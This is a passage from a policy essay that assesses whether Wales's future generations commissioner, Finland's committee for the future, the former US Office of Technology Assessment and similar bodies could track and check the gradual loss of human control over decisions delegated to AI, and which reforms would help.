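A citizens' panel would not necessarily make the office more popular with legislators. Avraham Michaeli, another member at the 2010 meeting, complained that when a judge chairs an inquiry, the public treats legislators who disagree as lesser authorities. A commissioner backed by a citizens' panel could put them in a similar position. Participation doesn't reliably protect an office either. Hungary's commissioner dealt with the public every day through their complaints, but this didn't protect the office. In Wales,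 two of the 2026 interviewees said a national conversation in 2014 gave communities a sense of ownership of the future generations law, but members of the public who met the Senedd committee a decade later had generally never heard of it.

Smith's argument is stronger for the erosion of human agency than for most long-term problems, because many of the people losing influence are alive. An overseer could ask benefit claimants whether getting a decision within a day is worth losing the chance to argue with a caseworker. It would still have to consider people not yet born, but it could do so without claiming to know their opinions. Averchenkova and colleagues defend future-oriented government because it keeps later generations able to make meaningful choices of their own. If nobody can know what those generations will want, that is a good reason to keep today's delegations reversible.

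## Do their remits, methods and powers fit the task?

Several writers have asked for something like an overseer of human agency, but they mostly propose new institutions. Kulveit and colleagues want someone to measure human influence but do not specify who. Sahoo proposes institutions for long-term prevention, with constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority can change.

Other proposals concern AI in general. Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo (2025), in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, want to connect the Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact, both adopted by United Nations members in September 2024. Their Global AI Foresight Network would link international organisations' thinking on AI and on future generations. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, outlines a European AI agency and argues that founding a new body may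 be quicker and cheaper than changing an old one. The Welsh commissioner also recommended a separate commission on AI.

The existing bodies are still worth testing, because they already have staff, legal powers or access to parliament that a new one would have to win. On the five tests they compare as follows:

| Test | Wales's commissioner | Finland's committee | OTA, 1972–1995 | Europe's assessment offices |
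|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Narrow: formal powers over 55 Welsh public bodies | Broad: any subject, public or private | Broad: any technology, mostly at committee chairs' request | Broad: any technology, though politicians often choose the subjects |
| Information | Good for listed bodies, nothing by right from firms | Weak: hearings, four staff and a small research budget | Good on paper: agencies had to help, and the board could subpoena | Mixed: strong expertise, mostly voluntary access |
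| Speed | About a year for the 2022 review | Slow: one government report a term, and long studies | Slow: 18 months to two years | Mixed: months for a briefing, often two years for a full study |
| Power to force a reply | Yes, in public and with reasons | Yes, if the full parliament adopts a resolution | None | Usually none |
| Independence and durability | Mixed: a fixed term, but ministers appoint and fund | Durable, but members belong to the parties they would criticise | Independent of the executive, but Congress closed it | Mixed: several have lasted decades, but Denmark and Flanders ended theirs |

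None of them passes every test. The technology assessment bodies and the Finnish committee have remits broad enough to follow a trend from shops to ministries. But politicians choose most of the assessment offices' subjects, and a party that has just automated an agency has little reason to ask what the agency's claimants have lost. The Welsh commissioner can choose his own subject, but he can demand answers only from public bodies.

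All four struggle to get information from private firms, which matters most for the economic side of the problem. OTA could subpoena companies but never did. France's office can ask for the powers of a parliamentary inquiry for up to six months, but the others depend largely on firms' goodwill. Even a cooperative firm can restrict what is published. METR, which tests AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. A parliamentary office that asked an insurer how many claims its software settles would probably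 start with less access than METR had.

The Welsh and Finnish institutions are the best at getting a reply. Finnish resolutions outlast elections, but most are too general to commit anyone to a specific action, whereas a Welsh recommendation can name one body and one practice. OTA could publish its work but could not require a reply, and most of the European offices are in the same position.

### A Welsh review of delegation to AI

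The commissioner's strongest power is the section 20 review. Suppose Derek Walker used it to examine how Welsh public bodies delegate decisions to AI, and looked at a council whose software ranks housing applications and a health board whose software orders its waiting lists. Both examples are imaginary.

Wales has already had a small dispute of this kind. According to the Morning Star's *Senedd report criticises use of AI in government decision*, a Senedd committee in 2026 criticised the use of AI in the review that led the government to close Industry Wales, a body that supported industry. A government spokesman defended the analysis behind the decision. The committee examined one closure after the event, whereas Walker could ask how many other decisions public bodies had made in the same way.

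He would first need a legal ground, and the Act's goals supply only an indirect one. The Act's definition of a prosperous Wales includes a skilled population and decent work, which suffer if AI removes the posts where beginners learn. The goal of a more equal Wales is at stake if only confident applicants can get past the software to a human being. But none of the seven goals mentions people's control over public decisions.

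The five ways of working fit better. Under "involvement", Walker could ask whether tenants had any say before the council bought the software. Under the long-term duty, he could ask whether the council could still allocate homes without the software in ten years, and under the duty to prevent problems, whether it is keeping enough trained staff to avoid depending on it. Ministers already accept that these duties apply to AI policy. The Welsh Government's *AI Plan for Wales integrated impact assessment* reviews the plan against ways of working such as integration and collaboration.

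However, section 20 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* only lets the commissioner review how a body takes account of the long-term impact of what it does under its well-being duty. Walker would therefore have to tie each AI system to an objective the body has set, or to a step it is taking towards one, and a council might object that its housing software is ordinary administration. Sophie Howe's review of procurement dealt with everyday purchasing, which suggests that a commissioner can read the section broadly. It also covered nine bodies at once, which the Act expressly allows. *Procuring well-being in Wales* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2021) records that Howe's office worked on the review with Cardiff University, and Walker would need similar help with the technical work.

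For each type of decision, he would need to know whether the software prepares the case, recommends an outcome or makes the decision. He would also need to know how often staff overrule the software, how long they spend on a case, and how an applicant can reach someone with the authority to change the result. To judge whether the arrangement could be reversed, he would need to find out how many employees could still do the work unaided and what it would cost to leave the contract.

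Some of this information may already exist. In late 2025 the government promised a national register of AI in the public sector, according to Government Transformation's *Wales launches national AI strategy with focus on public service transformation*. An all-Wales survey followed in January 2026, and *AI Landscape Survey* (Giles, 2026) explains that its findings are meant to feed a register of AI activity. The Welsh Government (2026) now holds the results, including data from councils. In response to a freedom of information request for them, it invoked an exemption for policy still being formulated. That exemption allows a government to withhold information from the public but doesn't forbid sharing it. A public body can refuse the commissioner only information that the law prohibits it from providing, so Walker could probably insist on seeing the results.

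A register alone would be of limited use to him. In New South Wales, auditors looked at ten agencies with significant AI use and found that all ten kept a register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. A better register is possible, and Wales's digital services body has recommended a common format, which the Welsh Government's *The algorithmic transparency recording standard (ATRS)* (2024) describes as a way to tell the public what algorithmic tools are in use, where and how. But even a complete list of tools would not show whether the people who approve their output ever disagree with it.

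Even the rate of disagreement is hard to interpret. If housing officers overrule the software in one case out of 200, the software may be very accurate, or the officers may have stopped checking. To find out which, Walker's team could, with the council's cooperation, take old applications whose correct outcome is known, attach a wrong recommendation to some of them, and count how many the officers catch. No applicant would lose a home because of the test. Repeating it two years later would show whether the officers were getting worse at catching errors.

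Walker might end by recommending that every council publish these figures annually and keep enough trained staff to decide a sample of cases without software. Each council would have to comply or publicly explain why not, but the Act sets no deadline for the reply, which weakens this duty when the subject is changing fast. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales explains on the office's website that a review also cannot overturn a decision already made. A family that the software had placed too low on the list would stay there unless the council reconsidered.

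In the review, Walker could talk to a willing software supplier, because he may advise any organisation whose work could contribute to the goals, but he has no power to question an unwilling one. He could require the council to hand over its contract and test results. The council can't hand over what the supplier never gave it, and it might argue that the law of confidence prevents it from sharing the rest. If the model's developer is in California, a Welsh recommendation would influence it only through what Welsh public bodies agree to demand when they buy.

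Powers kept by the UK government would leave an even larger gap. Westminster controls most social security, employment law and data protection, so Walker could not examine a jobcentre in Cardiff or require employers to consult their staff about AI. A resident might get a proper explanation from a person when she applies for a council flat but none when she claims disability benefit, the kind of case the imaginary benefits office handles.

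Walker has chosen to review energy policy instead. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) reports that he announced the section 20 review in July, with two months of public involvement before he settled its exact focus. He has a little over three years left in office, a small budget and no reserves. He could carry out another large review in that time, but AI would have to compete with every other long-term problem in Wales.

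### Could these bodies measure human influence?

A review like this would measure influence over a few public services. Kulveit and colleagues have a much wider scope in mind, as three of their suggested measures show.

One is the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. This comes closest to what an overseer of the economy would want to know, but none of the four kinds of body could collect it today. Companies have no duty to report it. They would also disagree about what counts as "major", and about whether a director who accepts the software's choice of factory site has made the decision or only signed it. As a partial substitute, a technology assessment office could visit workplaces, as OTA did in its study of monitored office workers, and ask managers which recommendations they feel able to refuse. The answers would be rough, and the companies with most to hide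 could decline to take part. The Welsh commissioner would be entitled to a version of the same figure for the public sector.

Another measure is AI's share of national output, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. A statistical agency would have to produce this figure, and it would need a new category in the national accounts because firms' spending on AI is now recorded under items such as software and bought-in services. A technology assessment office could explain why the figure matters and press for it, and Finland's committee could put the request into a parliamentary resolution. The figure would still need careful interpretation, because AI might produce much of a country's output while people decided what it made, or produce little while making most of the important choices.

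Of the three measures, the complexity of legislation is the easiest to collect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest it as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law they live under. Parliaments hold the texts of their laws going back decades, so an office such as Britain's POST could count cross-references or test readability each year at little cost. But this measure is also the least informative about AI. Tax law was hard to follow long before language models existed, and a citizen with a good AI assistant may cope with a complicated statute better than her parents coped with a simple one. A readability score would not capture her dependence on the assistant.

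The bodies can therefore collect some figures easily but cannot get the most revealing ones. Even with better access, they would still have to distinguish AI that helps people exercise influence from AI that displaces them, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question. If software writes nine-tenths of a council's letters, its staff may have more time to see residents in person, or the council may have fewer staff. The bodies need to measure what people can still do as well as how much AI does, and the test with planted errors is one of the few ways to measure what people can still do.

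### Too early or too late

Anyone who watches over a new technology faces the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a society can change a technology easily but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, firms, habits and laws have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

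The benefits office illustrates both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. In its first year, the ministry could cancel the software for the price of a contract, but an overseer would have little to report except shorter queues. After ten years, the overseer could document that claimants no longer reach anyone with authority, but the caseworkers who knew how to decide a claim would have retired. Collingridge advised preferring choices that people can correct later, which somewhat reduces the need for prediction. An overseer could check every year whether the ministry is still able to decide claims itself, without having to prove in advance that it will want to.

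The same dilemma applies to the overseers. Stix points out that new institutions for AI are hard to change once they exist, so an early mistake about remit or membership can constrain later policy. A government that waits until it understands gradual disempowerment may design a better overseer, but by then it may have lost some of the officials who would run it.

AI is an unusually hard case because it improves so quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, find that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At the current pace of doubling, an 18-month assessment, which was quick for OTA, spans five doublings, a 32-fold increase. If models could manage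 a one-hour task when the office began its study, they could manage a 32-hour task, about four working days, when it published. Even a year-long section 20 review would span more than three doublings, a factor of about ten.

These figures are approximate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a writer using the name ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although one source of bias remained untested. A 10% change either way would change the factor of 32 to between about 23 and 47. The lengths themselves were much less certain, and one plausible error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

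METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with checkable answers, and ordinary work is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google released about real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. An overseer should therefore not assume that a housing department can hand over 32 times as much work to AI as it could 18 months ago.

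A better reply to the problem of speed is that an overseer of slow social change does not need to keep up with each model. Health statisticians can follow smoking without testing every new brand of cigarette. An overseer would count how many officials can still decide a case themselves and how many applicants reach such an official. These numbers depend on retirements, training and contracts, so they take years to change. AI use also spreads more slowly than AI's abilities improve. Even the rapid uptake among American workers in early 2025 was much slower than the improvement on the benchmark.

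I don't think any of this justifies a two-year study, though. A better model can suddenly make it practical to delegate a decision that everybody had assumed would stay with people. In 2024, EPTA's members reported that automating actual decisions was still mostly not being considered, and a questionnaire written on that assumption would soon be out of date. The overseer would need to revise its list of decisions every few months but keep its core measures unchanged for years. European offices that write short briefings could do the revising, but all of them would find it harder to keep the measures unchanged.

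### Losses to the living, and the years after a report

A commissioner for future generations might be the wrong person to protect people whose influence is shrinking now. Section 20 concerns the ability of *future* generations to meet their needs, but a claimant who can't reach a caseworker has a problem today. Walker would have to argue that if a council loses the ability to make its own decisions, its residents in 2050 will inherit a system they can't control. That argument is sound, but it treats the claimant's problem only as evidence of harm to future residents.

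The Welsh law partly resolves this difficulty because it also protects present needs, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales counts people alive now among those the job is meant to serve. The commissioner can also hold a joint review with the commissioners for children, older people or the Welsh language when their subjects overlap, and the advisory panel includes trade union and business representatives. A joint review with the Older People's Commissioner could start with patients who cannot get past an automated appointment system, then examine what later patients will lose. Technology assessment offices avoid the difficulty because their job is to study effects on society whenever they occur.

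A more serious complaint is that these bodies write reports when the problem needs to be tracked over time. OTA counted monitored workers only once, and EPTA moved on to other subjects after its report on AI and democracy.

Wales again has part of a remedy, because the commissioner can recommend new national indicators to ministers. If they agreed to include, for example, the share of residents who could get a person to reconsider a public decision, the government would have to publish the result every year, whether or not a commissioner was interested. Ministers can refuse, because the duty to follow recommendations from a review doesn't cover advice on indicators. A new Future Trends Report is also due within a year of the May 2026 election, and the commissioner's team is helping with it, so the team could raise delegation there without any new power. The Landscape Survey would be much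 more useful if the government repeated it with the same questions.

Finland's repeated technology rankings and the regular monitoring reports for the Austrian parliament show that assessment bodies can track a subject over time. But they track which technologies are coming, and nobody has yet asked them to track whether people or AI systems make decisions. The objection is right about what these bodies have done so far, but it is weaker as a claim about what they could do, since repeating a survey costs less than designing one.

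### Would the overseer decline as well?

These overseers are part of the state they are supposed to watch. Kulveit and colleagues warn that oversight boards may remain in place but struggle to exercise real control over the AI systems that carry out policy. Those systems may be too complex for people to review, so the reviewers may turn to more AI. Sahoo makes a related point about appeals, audits and other procedures for contesting decisions. These would be least useful when people most needed them, because they depend on expertise, upkeep and people with enough standing to challenge a ministry, all of which become scarce as delegation to AI spreads.

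Early signs of dependence on AI are easy to find, though they are not signs of failure. The Finnish committee's latest ranking of technologies has appendices designed mainly for AI to read. Audit Wales' *Annual report and accounts* mentions an initiative to find out whether AI could make its work more productive. The auditors seem alert to the danger. Local Government Lawyer's *New Audit Wales code strengthens guidance on AI* reports that their July 2026 code takes account of AI and requires professional scepticism. Scepticism is harder to maintain when auditors have long documents to check and little time.

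If an overseer and a ministry use models from the same company, they may also share blind spots. The ministry's software could misread a certain kind of disability claim, and the overseer's software could make the same mistake and miss the error. An overseer could reduce this risk by having people examine a random sample of files without AI, and by publishing how often their findings differ from those of its own AI. This would take time, but it would keep a few people in practice and hold the overseer to the same test it applies to everyone else. Refusing to use AI is less realistic, because an office with £1.6 million a year could not review the output of a largely automated public sector without it.

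The more serious problem is that these bodies depend on the state. They achieve nearly everything by embarrassing the government. A commissioner publishes a finding, journalists and opposition members take it up, and the minister worries about losing votes. If the gradual disempowerment argument is correct, a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes will worry less about what they think. Even accurate critical reports will then lose their influence, though the office could keep receiving the replies the law requires for years.

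I don't think any of the four has a full answer. The partial answer is that an overseer does most of its good early, while ministers still fear voters and enough officials remember how to do the work. Sahoo's simulations may be weak evidence, but they fit that reading, since safeguards gained about a decade in them. A society that used that time to keep its delegations reversible might never reach the point where nobody needs to listen to the overseer.

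## Which reforms or new designs would do better?

If an overseer does most of its good early, a modest reform that takes effect in 2029 may be worth more than an ideal body that opens in 2040. Wales has the most specific plans, with dates. American campaigners have designed a new office for Congress, and the EU has published a strategy. Britain's Climate Change Committee is a useful comparison because it already combines regular measurement with a duty on ministers to reply.

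### Taking a council to court

The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee asked the next Welsh government to consider letting the commissioner bring a legal challenge when a public body's decision goes against the Act's principles and goals. Anyone who wants to use the Act in court has to seek judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The commissioner called this "a difficult and costly procedure" in a letter quoted by the Caerphilly Observer. He understood that none of the very few attempts had obtained a court's permission to proceed.

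A commissioner would have a better chance than a resident, because his staff know the Act and the law would expressly allow him to sue. Suppose a council let software rank housing applicants without consulting any tenants. He could ask a judge to rule that the council had ignored its duty to involve people. But the council might hold a consultation and keep the software, so the reform would do more to help him force a reply than to help him reverse a delegation. A single contested case could also take a large share of his small budget.

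Witnesses suggested other ways to enforce the Act, such as having an ombudsman rule on non-compliance or letting the commissioner issue directives. Howe wanted a narrower power to go to court when a public body fails to meet the requirements of a section 20 review. The committee favored a general right to sue rather than the more drastic options, because it feared that much stronger enforcement would damage the commissioner's relationship with public bodies.

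Howe's version suits delegation to AI better than the committee's. A judge can easily settle whether a council handed over its records and answered a recommendation, but whether ranking software makes Wales "more equal" is mostly a political question. The threat of a court order would often be enough, which would keep costs down. Ministers could also add a deadline for replies, since the Act doesn't set one. The previous government had not considered any of these ideas and saw no need for more enforcement, but the current one could decide differently.

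### A different paymaster

The same committee wants the government to consider having the Senedd, rather than ministers, appoint and fund the commissioner. Its target for changing the law is late 2028 or early 2029, so that the new rules would apply to Derek Walker's successor. The change would make the commissioner more independent, since a commissioner could review the government without asking it to pay.

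Having the Welsh parliament fund the commissioner would not guarantee the office's survival. Israel's commissioner worked inside parliament and the US Office of Technology Assessment got its money from Congress, yet both legislatures let them close. A Welsh government with a majority could still cut the budget, although it would have to do so in front of the opposition. Fixing the budget for the commissioner's whole seven-year term would probably protect the office more than changing who pays.

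None of the committee's eight recommendations would let the commissioner demand information from a software supplier, or give him a public moment at which to object to a delegation. The *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2026) lists "AI & the Future" as a critical focus, and *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (Price, 2026) reports that in November Walker called for a pause on approving new AI data centres until Wales has national guidance and safeguards. He has no power to impose a pause, but data centres, like the M4 relief road, do have such a public moment because they need planning permission, so opponents know what to oppose and when.

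A council that lets software settle its clear cases needs no such permission. The law could require public bodies to publish a notice, say, three months before they hand a type of decision to AI. The notice would state who could reverse the arrangement and how, and would give the commissioner, staff and residents a date to work towards. The requirement would also create paperwork, and a council that expanded its software's role in small steps might never have to publish a notice.

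### A committee for the future in Cardiff

Before the May 2026 election, Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, also called on the Senedd to set up a committee for the future like those in Finland and Lithuania. He wanted it to strengthen scrutiny across government and help the public understand long-term policy. Such a committee could follow delegation to AI across ministries, from housing to health, and question ministers who had given the commissioner an evasive reply.

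The new Senedd has not followed this advice so far. Nation.Cymru's *New Senedd committees confirmed* lists no committee for the future among the main committees agreed in June. The Act went instead to a committee that also covers justice, trade, elections and relations with other governments, according to the Senedd's *Constitution, Justice and External Affairs Committee* page. Plaid Cymru, which leads the government, has four of the committee's nine seats, Reform has three, and Labour and the Conservatives have one each, so the other parties can together outvote Plaid if it tries to protect a minister.

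That balance makes Finnish-style consensus less likely, and consensus has its own drawbacks. In *Protecting the Interests of Future Generations*, a paper on reforming British institutions, Anderson asks whether Finland's committee works because Finnish politics is unusually unpolarised and Finnish committees normally meet in private. He also wonders whether bodies that depend on agreement between parties have to avoid many of the most important questions. The existing committee could hold a public hearing on delegation to AI every year. The public might learn more from a few hours of hostile questions than from a long report that everyone had agreed on.

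Scotland offers a cheaper model. Its parliament considered a committee for the future in 2004 but chose a separate Futures Forum, which organised talks and research. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Senedd for Future Generations* (2026), the Scottish Parliament's corporate body has agreed to dissolve the forum as a company and run a futures service within parliament. Staff in such a service could brief every committee on delegation to AI, but they could not summon a minister.

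All these reforms are limited by Welsh powers. Anderson proposes a commissioner for the whole United Kingdom, perhaps joined to the Climate Change Committee, and a committee for future generations in the House of Lords. A UK commissioner could examine a jobcentre in Cardiff, which Walker cannot do. Anderson also suggests that courts should interpret laws, as far as possible, in ways compatible with future generations' interests, and tell Parliament when they can't. Judges already do something similar with human rights, but they would have far less guidance here because there is no agreed list of future people's rights.

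### A successor to OTA

American reformers have concentrated on information and speed. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman 2020), a paper for Harvard's Ash Center, compares three options for Congress: enlarging the technology unit at its audit agency, GAO; reviving OTA with new rules; or doing both and dividing the work between them. Graves and Schuman, who had both campaigned for OTA's return, prefer the third option.

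In their plan, GAO would do most of OTA's old work but concentrate on federal programmes and spending. A smaller Technology Assessment Service would look further ahead and scan for emerging technologies. The two would be separate partly because of GAO's culture. Outside reviewers praised GAO's first pilot assessment, on biometric border checks, but warned that technology assessment needs a very different culture from auditing. In the invented benefits office, for example, an assessor should notice that claimants no longer had anyone to argue with, which an auditor might not consider a fault.

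Graves and Schuman would widen the new service's scope to include ethics, borrow methods of public participation from abroad, and make it more useful to ordinary members of Congress. They would also give its director more authority, which would matter most for watching a slow trend because the committee chairs on OTA's board had preferred their own studies.

Money is a smaller obstacle than politics. GAO expected its unit's staff of about 70 to cost $15 million in fiscal 2020. But a small service devoted to the long term would be about as easy to abolish as OTA was, unless many members of Congress came to rely on it. In a 2019 study for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended expanding GAO and creating a congressional science adviser to scan for future developments and help committees recruit experts. It did not recommend a separate assessment office.

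That proposal addresses a problem that Graves and Schuman also recognise. Committees have fewer senior staff than in 1995, and party leaders make more of the decisions, so a revived OTA could write excellent reports that its readers have no time to use. Their main recommendations don't include requiring agencies to reply to reports, though this would give a report some effect even if few members read it. Congress could also require the office to repeat a few measurements every two years, whatever else members asked for.

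### Europe's strategy

The EU has a Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, but the title's similarity to the Welsh commissioner's is misleading. The EU commissioner, Glenn Micallef, who also covers youth, culture and sport, is a member of the European Commission, the EU's executive. He can argue for young and future people when the Commission makes policy, but he is part of the institution that an overseer would have to criticise.

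The European Commission adopted its first *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* on 5 March 2026. It is a communication, a type of document that sets out policy without creating legal duties, and Euronews' *European Commission presents intergenerational fairness strategy* (2026) calls it non-binding. The Commission promises a "youth check" on policies and more use of foresight, according to EPR's *European Commission Unveils Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*. Creatives Unite's *From Boomers to Zoomers* (2026) also lists a forum on demography, training materials to help public administrations think about the future, and an index of how well countries protect future generations.

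AI does not seem to be central. EPR lists digitalisation as one of several long-term challenges, alongside demographic and climate change, and *Glenn Micallef launches EU strategy to empower future generations* (Singh, 2026) mentions concern about AI's effect on future employment. Losing jobs to AI is part of the erosion of human agency, but software could make most of a country's public decisions even if everyone still had work.

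The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, complains that the strategy relies on dialogue and the exchange of good practice and lacks enforceable measures. The index is the strategy's most promising part for an overseer. If it included the share of people who can get a human to reconsider a public decision, governments could compare themselves with their neighbours. The Commission would need to publish this figure separately, because a single overall score would hide it.

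The *Submission to the EU Intergenerational Fairness Strategy* from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, asked for mandatory assessments of how technology, climate and economic policies affect later generations, covering the harm of doing nothing as well as the risks of acting. It also asked for permanent citizens' assemblies and an independent agency to enforce digital law. The assessments would take place while officials draft a policy, a stage in which most existing bodies have no role. But officials could comply only on paper, as some have in Wales.

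One of the centre's requests closely resembles the argument about gradual disempowerment. Under the heading "preserve distributed agency", the centre recommends investing in technologies that add to people's abilities and spread ownership, and warns that institutions may otherwise lose their incentive to serve human interests. It speaks of *extending the period* in which people remain economically and politically relevant, which suggests that it expects that period to end.

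The centre also wants zones where new computing infrastructure could get its permits through a single 180-day process, in part so that Europe depends less on foreign suppliers. Walker wants Wales to stop approving AI data centres for now. Both claim to act for future generations, and nobody can ask those generations which of them is right. An overseer's position would be easier to defend if it measured what people can still decide and left elected politicians to judge which technologies to speed up.

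### How Britain watches its emissions

Climate policy has the closest thing to a working model. Averchenkova and colleagues note that parliaments increasingly pass framework laws, which set long-term goals and make particular institutions responsible for them. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 is a leading example. It sets a target for 2050, now net zero emissions, and requires the government to set five-year "carbon budgets" that limit the country's total emissions. The government sets each budget about 12 years before it begins, after advice from the independent Climate Change Committee. The committee reports to Parliament on progress every year, and ministers must respond by mid-October.

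The committee cannot order ministers to act, but the Act gives its findings more force than the Welsh commissioner's recommendations, because anyone can compare emissions with a legal limit. Courts can use that limit too. In 2022 and 2024, environmental groups persuaded the High Court that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets did not satisfy the Act, and ministers had to revise them.

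The committee's effect on emissions is harder to establish. Britain met its first three carbon budgets, and its emissions have roughly halved since 1990. But they were already falling before the Act, and the decline of coal and the 2008 recession would have reduced them further without the committee. The court cases are better evidence, since they show ministers changing a plan because of duties in the Act. Even this arrangement is not secure. The Conservatives, who supported the Act in 2008, promised in October 2025 to repeal it.

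The committee reports every year, which makes it fast, and it is good at forcing a reply. But its main advantage as an overseer is the quality of its data. Britain already had an official inventory of greenhouse gases, so the committee could start comparing results with targets almost immediately. An overseer of human agency would first have to create its own inventory.

### What could replace a carbon budget?

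A carbon budget works because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. Britain can offset higher emissions from farms with lower ones from power stations. Gains and losses in human influence do not offset each other in this way. A resident who gains a say over the local park has not been compensated for losing the chance to challenge a benefit decision. Scientists can also estimate how much warming a given quantity of carbon will cause, but nobody can calculate how many decisions people must keep to remain in control.

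A national "influence budget" would therefore be misleading. A set of minimum standards, each for a particular public service, would be more practical. For the invented benefits office, a law might require that:

- a claimant can reach, within ten working days, an official with the authority to change the decision;
- caseworkers catch at least 80% of the errors that testers deliberately plant in the software's recommendations;
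- the office can decide a tenth of its normal caseload for a month without the software.

The figures are illustrative, but together the standards would protect access to a person, the quality of human checking and the ability to reverse delegation to AI. A failure to meet any one of them would be as easy to identify as a breach of a carbon budget.

The tests need not cost much. If testers mixed 400 old files with planted errors into a year's ordinary work, and each file took an hour to check, the checking would take 400 hours. That is about a quarter of one full-time job, or ten hours for each of the office's original forty caseworkers. If the caseworkers caught about 80% of the errors, the result would be accurate to within roughly four percentage points, so an overseer could distinguish a real fall, such as from 80% to 65%, from chance variation. Keeping enough trained staff to run part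 of the office without software would cost much more, and a finance ministry would surely object.

Managers would also look for ways to meet the standards with as little effort as possible. For example, they could employ one official who had the authority to change any decision but no time to review them properly. To detect this, the overseer would have to examine a sample of appeals and count how often the official changed the result. The standards should also not force people to do work that software does better. Most claimants would rather get a correct award quickly than wait months for one prepared by a person, but they need a way to reach a person when the award is wrong or the rule is cruel.

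Standards of this kind fit public services best. A government could extend some of them to banks, insurers and energy companies, which already have regulators and complaints procedures. The standards would be much harder to apply to a company's internal decisions, and they could hardly apply to culture, since no official can set a minimum share of songs or opinions that must come from people.

Someone would also have to choose the levels, and experts have no special claim to make that choice. The Senedd committee recommended a new national conversation by the end of 2029, modelled on "The Wales We Want", which involved over 5,000 people in 2014 according to The Good Lobby. It could ask people which decisions they want a human to be able to reverse, and how much delay or expense they would accept for this. Fairbrother's six-country survey of 2024 found broad support for such institutions,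 which suggests that the public would welcome an overseer, but people may be less willing to pay for the caseworkers it recommends keeping.

### One new body or three existing ones

A government that wanted all this could create a single new body modelled on the Climate Change Committee. Parliament would give it a right to data from ministries and large companies, require it to publish the results every year, and set a deadline for ministers to reply. With one body responsible, nobody could assume that someone else was watching. Creating one might also be quicker than reforming an existing body, as Stix argues for AI agencies, since none has all these powers.

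But the same staff would have to measure the trend and criticise those responsible for it. A minister who resented the criticism would have a reason to attack the figures as well. If a later government closed the body, the measurements would probably stop too.

The alternative is to divide the work. A technology assessment office would collect the figures, a commissioner would demand replies, and a parliamentary committee would question ministers in public. Suppose the office found that benefits caseworkers were catching 60% of planted errors, down from 85% two years earlier. The commissioner could recommend more training and smaller caseloads, and the ministry would have three months to agree or explain why not. If the ministry blamed a shortage of money, the committee could ask the minister how much the software had saved. The office would check the next year's figures for any improvement.

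This arrangement lets each institution do what it already does best. An office such as Germany's TAB, which depends on agreement between parties, could publish annual figures without accusing anyone and leave accusations to the commissioner. If a government abolished the commissioner, the office would still publish the figures. In a country that already had most of the necessary institutions, the arrangement would also cost less than a new body.

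Few countries have both a future-generations commissioner and a parliamentary body that assesses technology. Wales has a commissioner but no technology assessment office of its own, and Finland has a committee that assesses technology but no commissioner. When three bodies share the work, each can also leave it to the others. To prevent this, the law would have to make one office responsible for the annual figures and set dates for publication, reply and hearing.

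With those conditions, dividing the work looks better than creating a single body, mainly because it separates the measurements from political argument about them. A country with none of the three institutions might do better to start with one new body and keep its statisticians independent of its advocates. Either way, parliament would have to pass a law requiring private companies to supply data, and the companies would probably resist that more than any other part of the plan.
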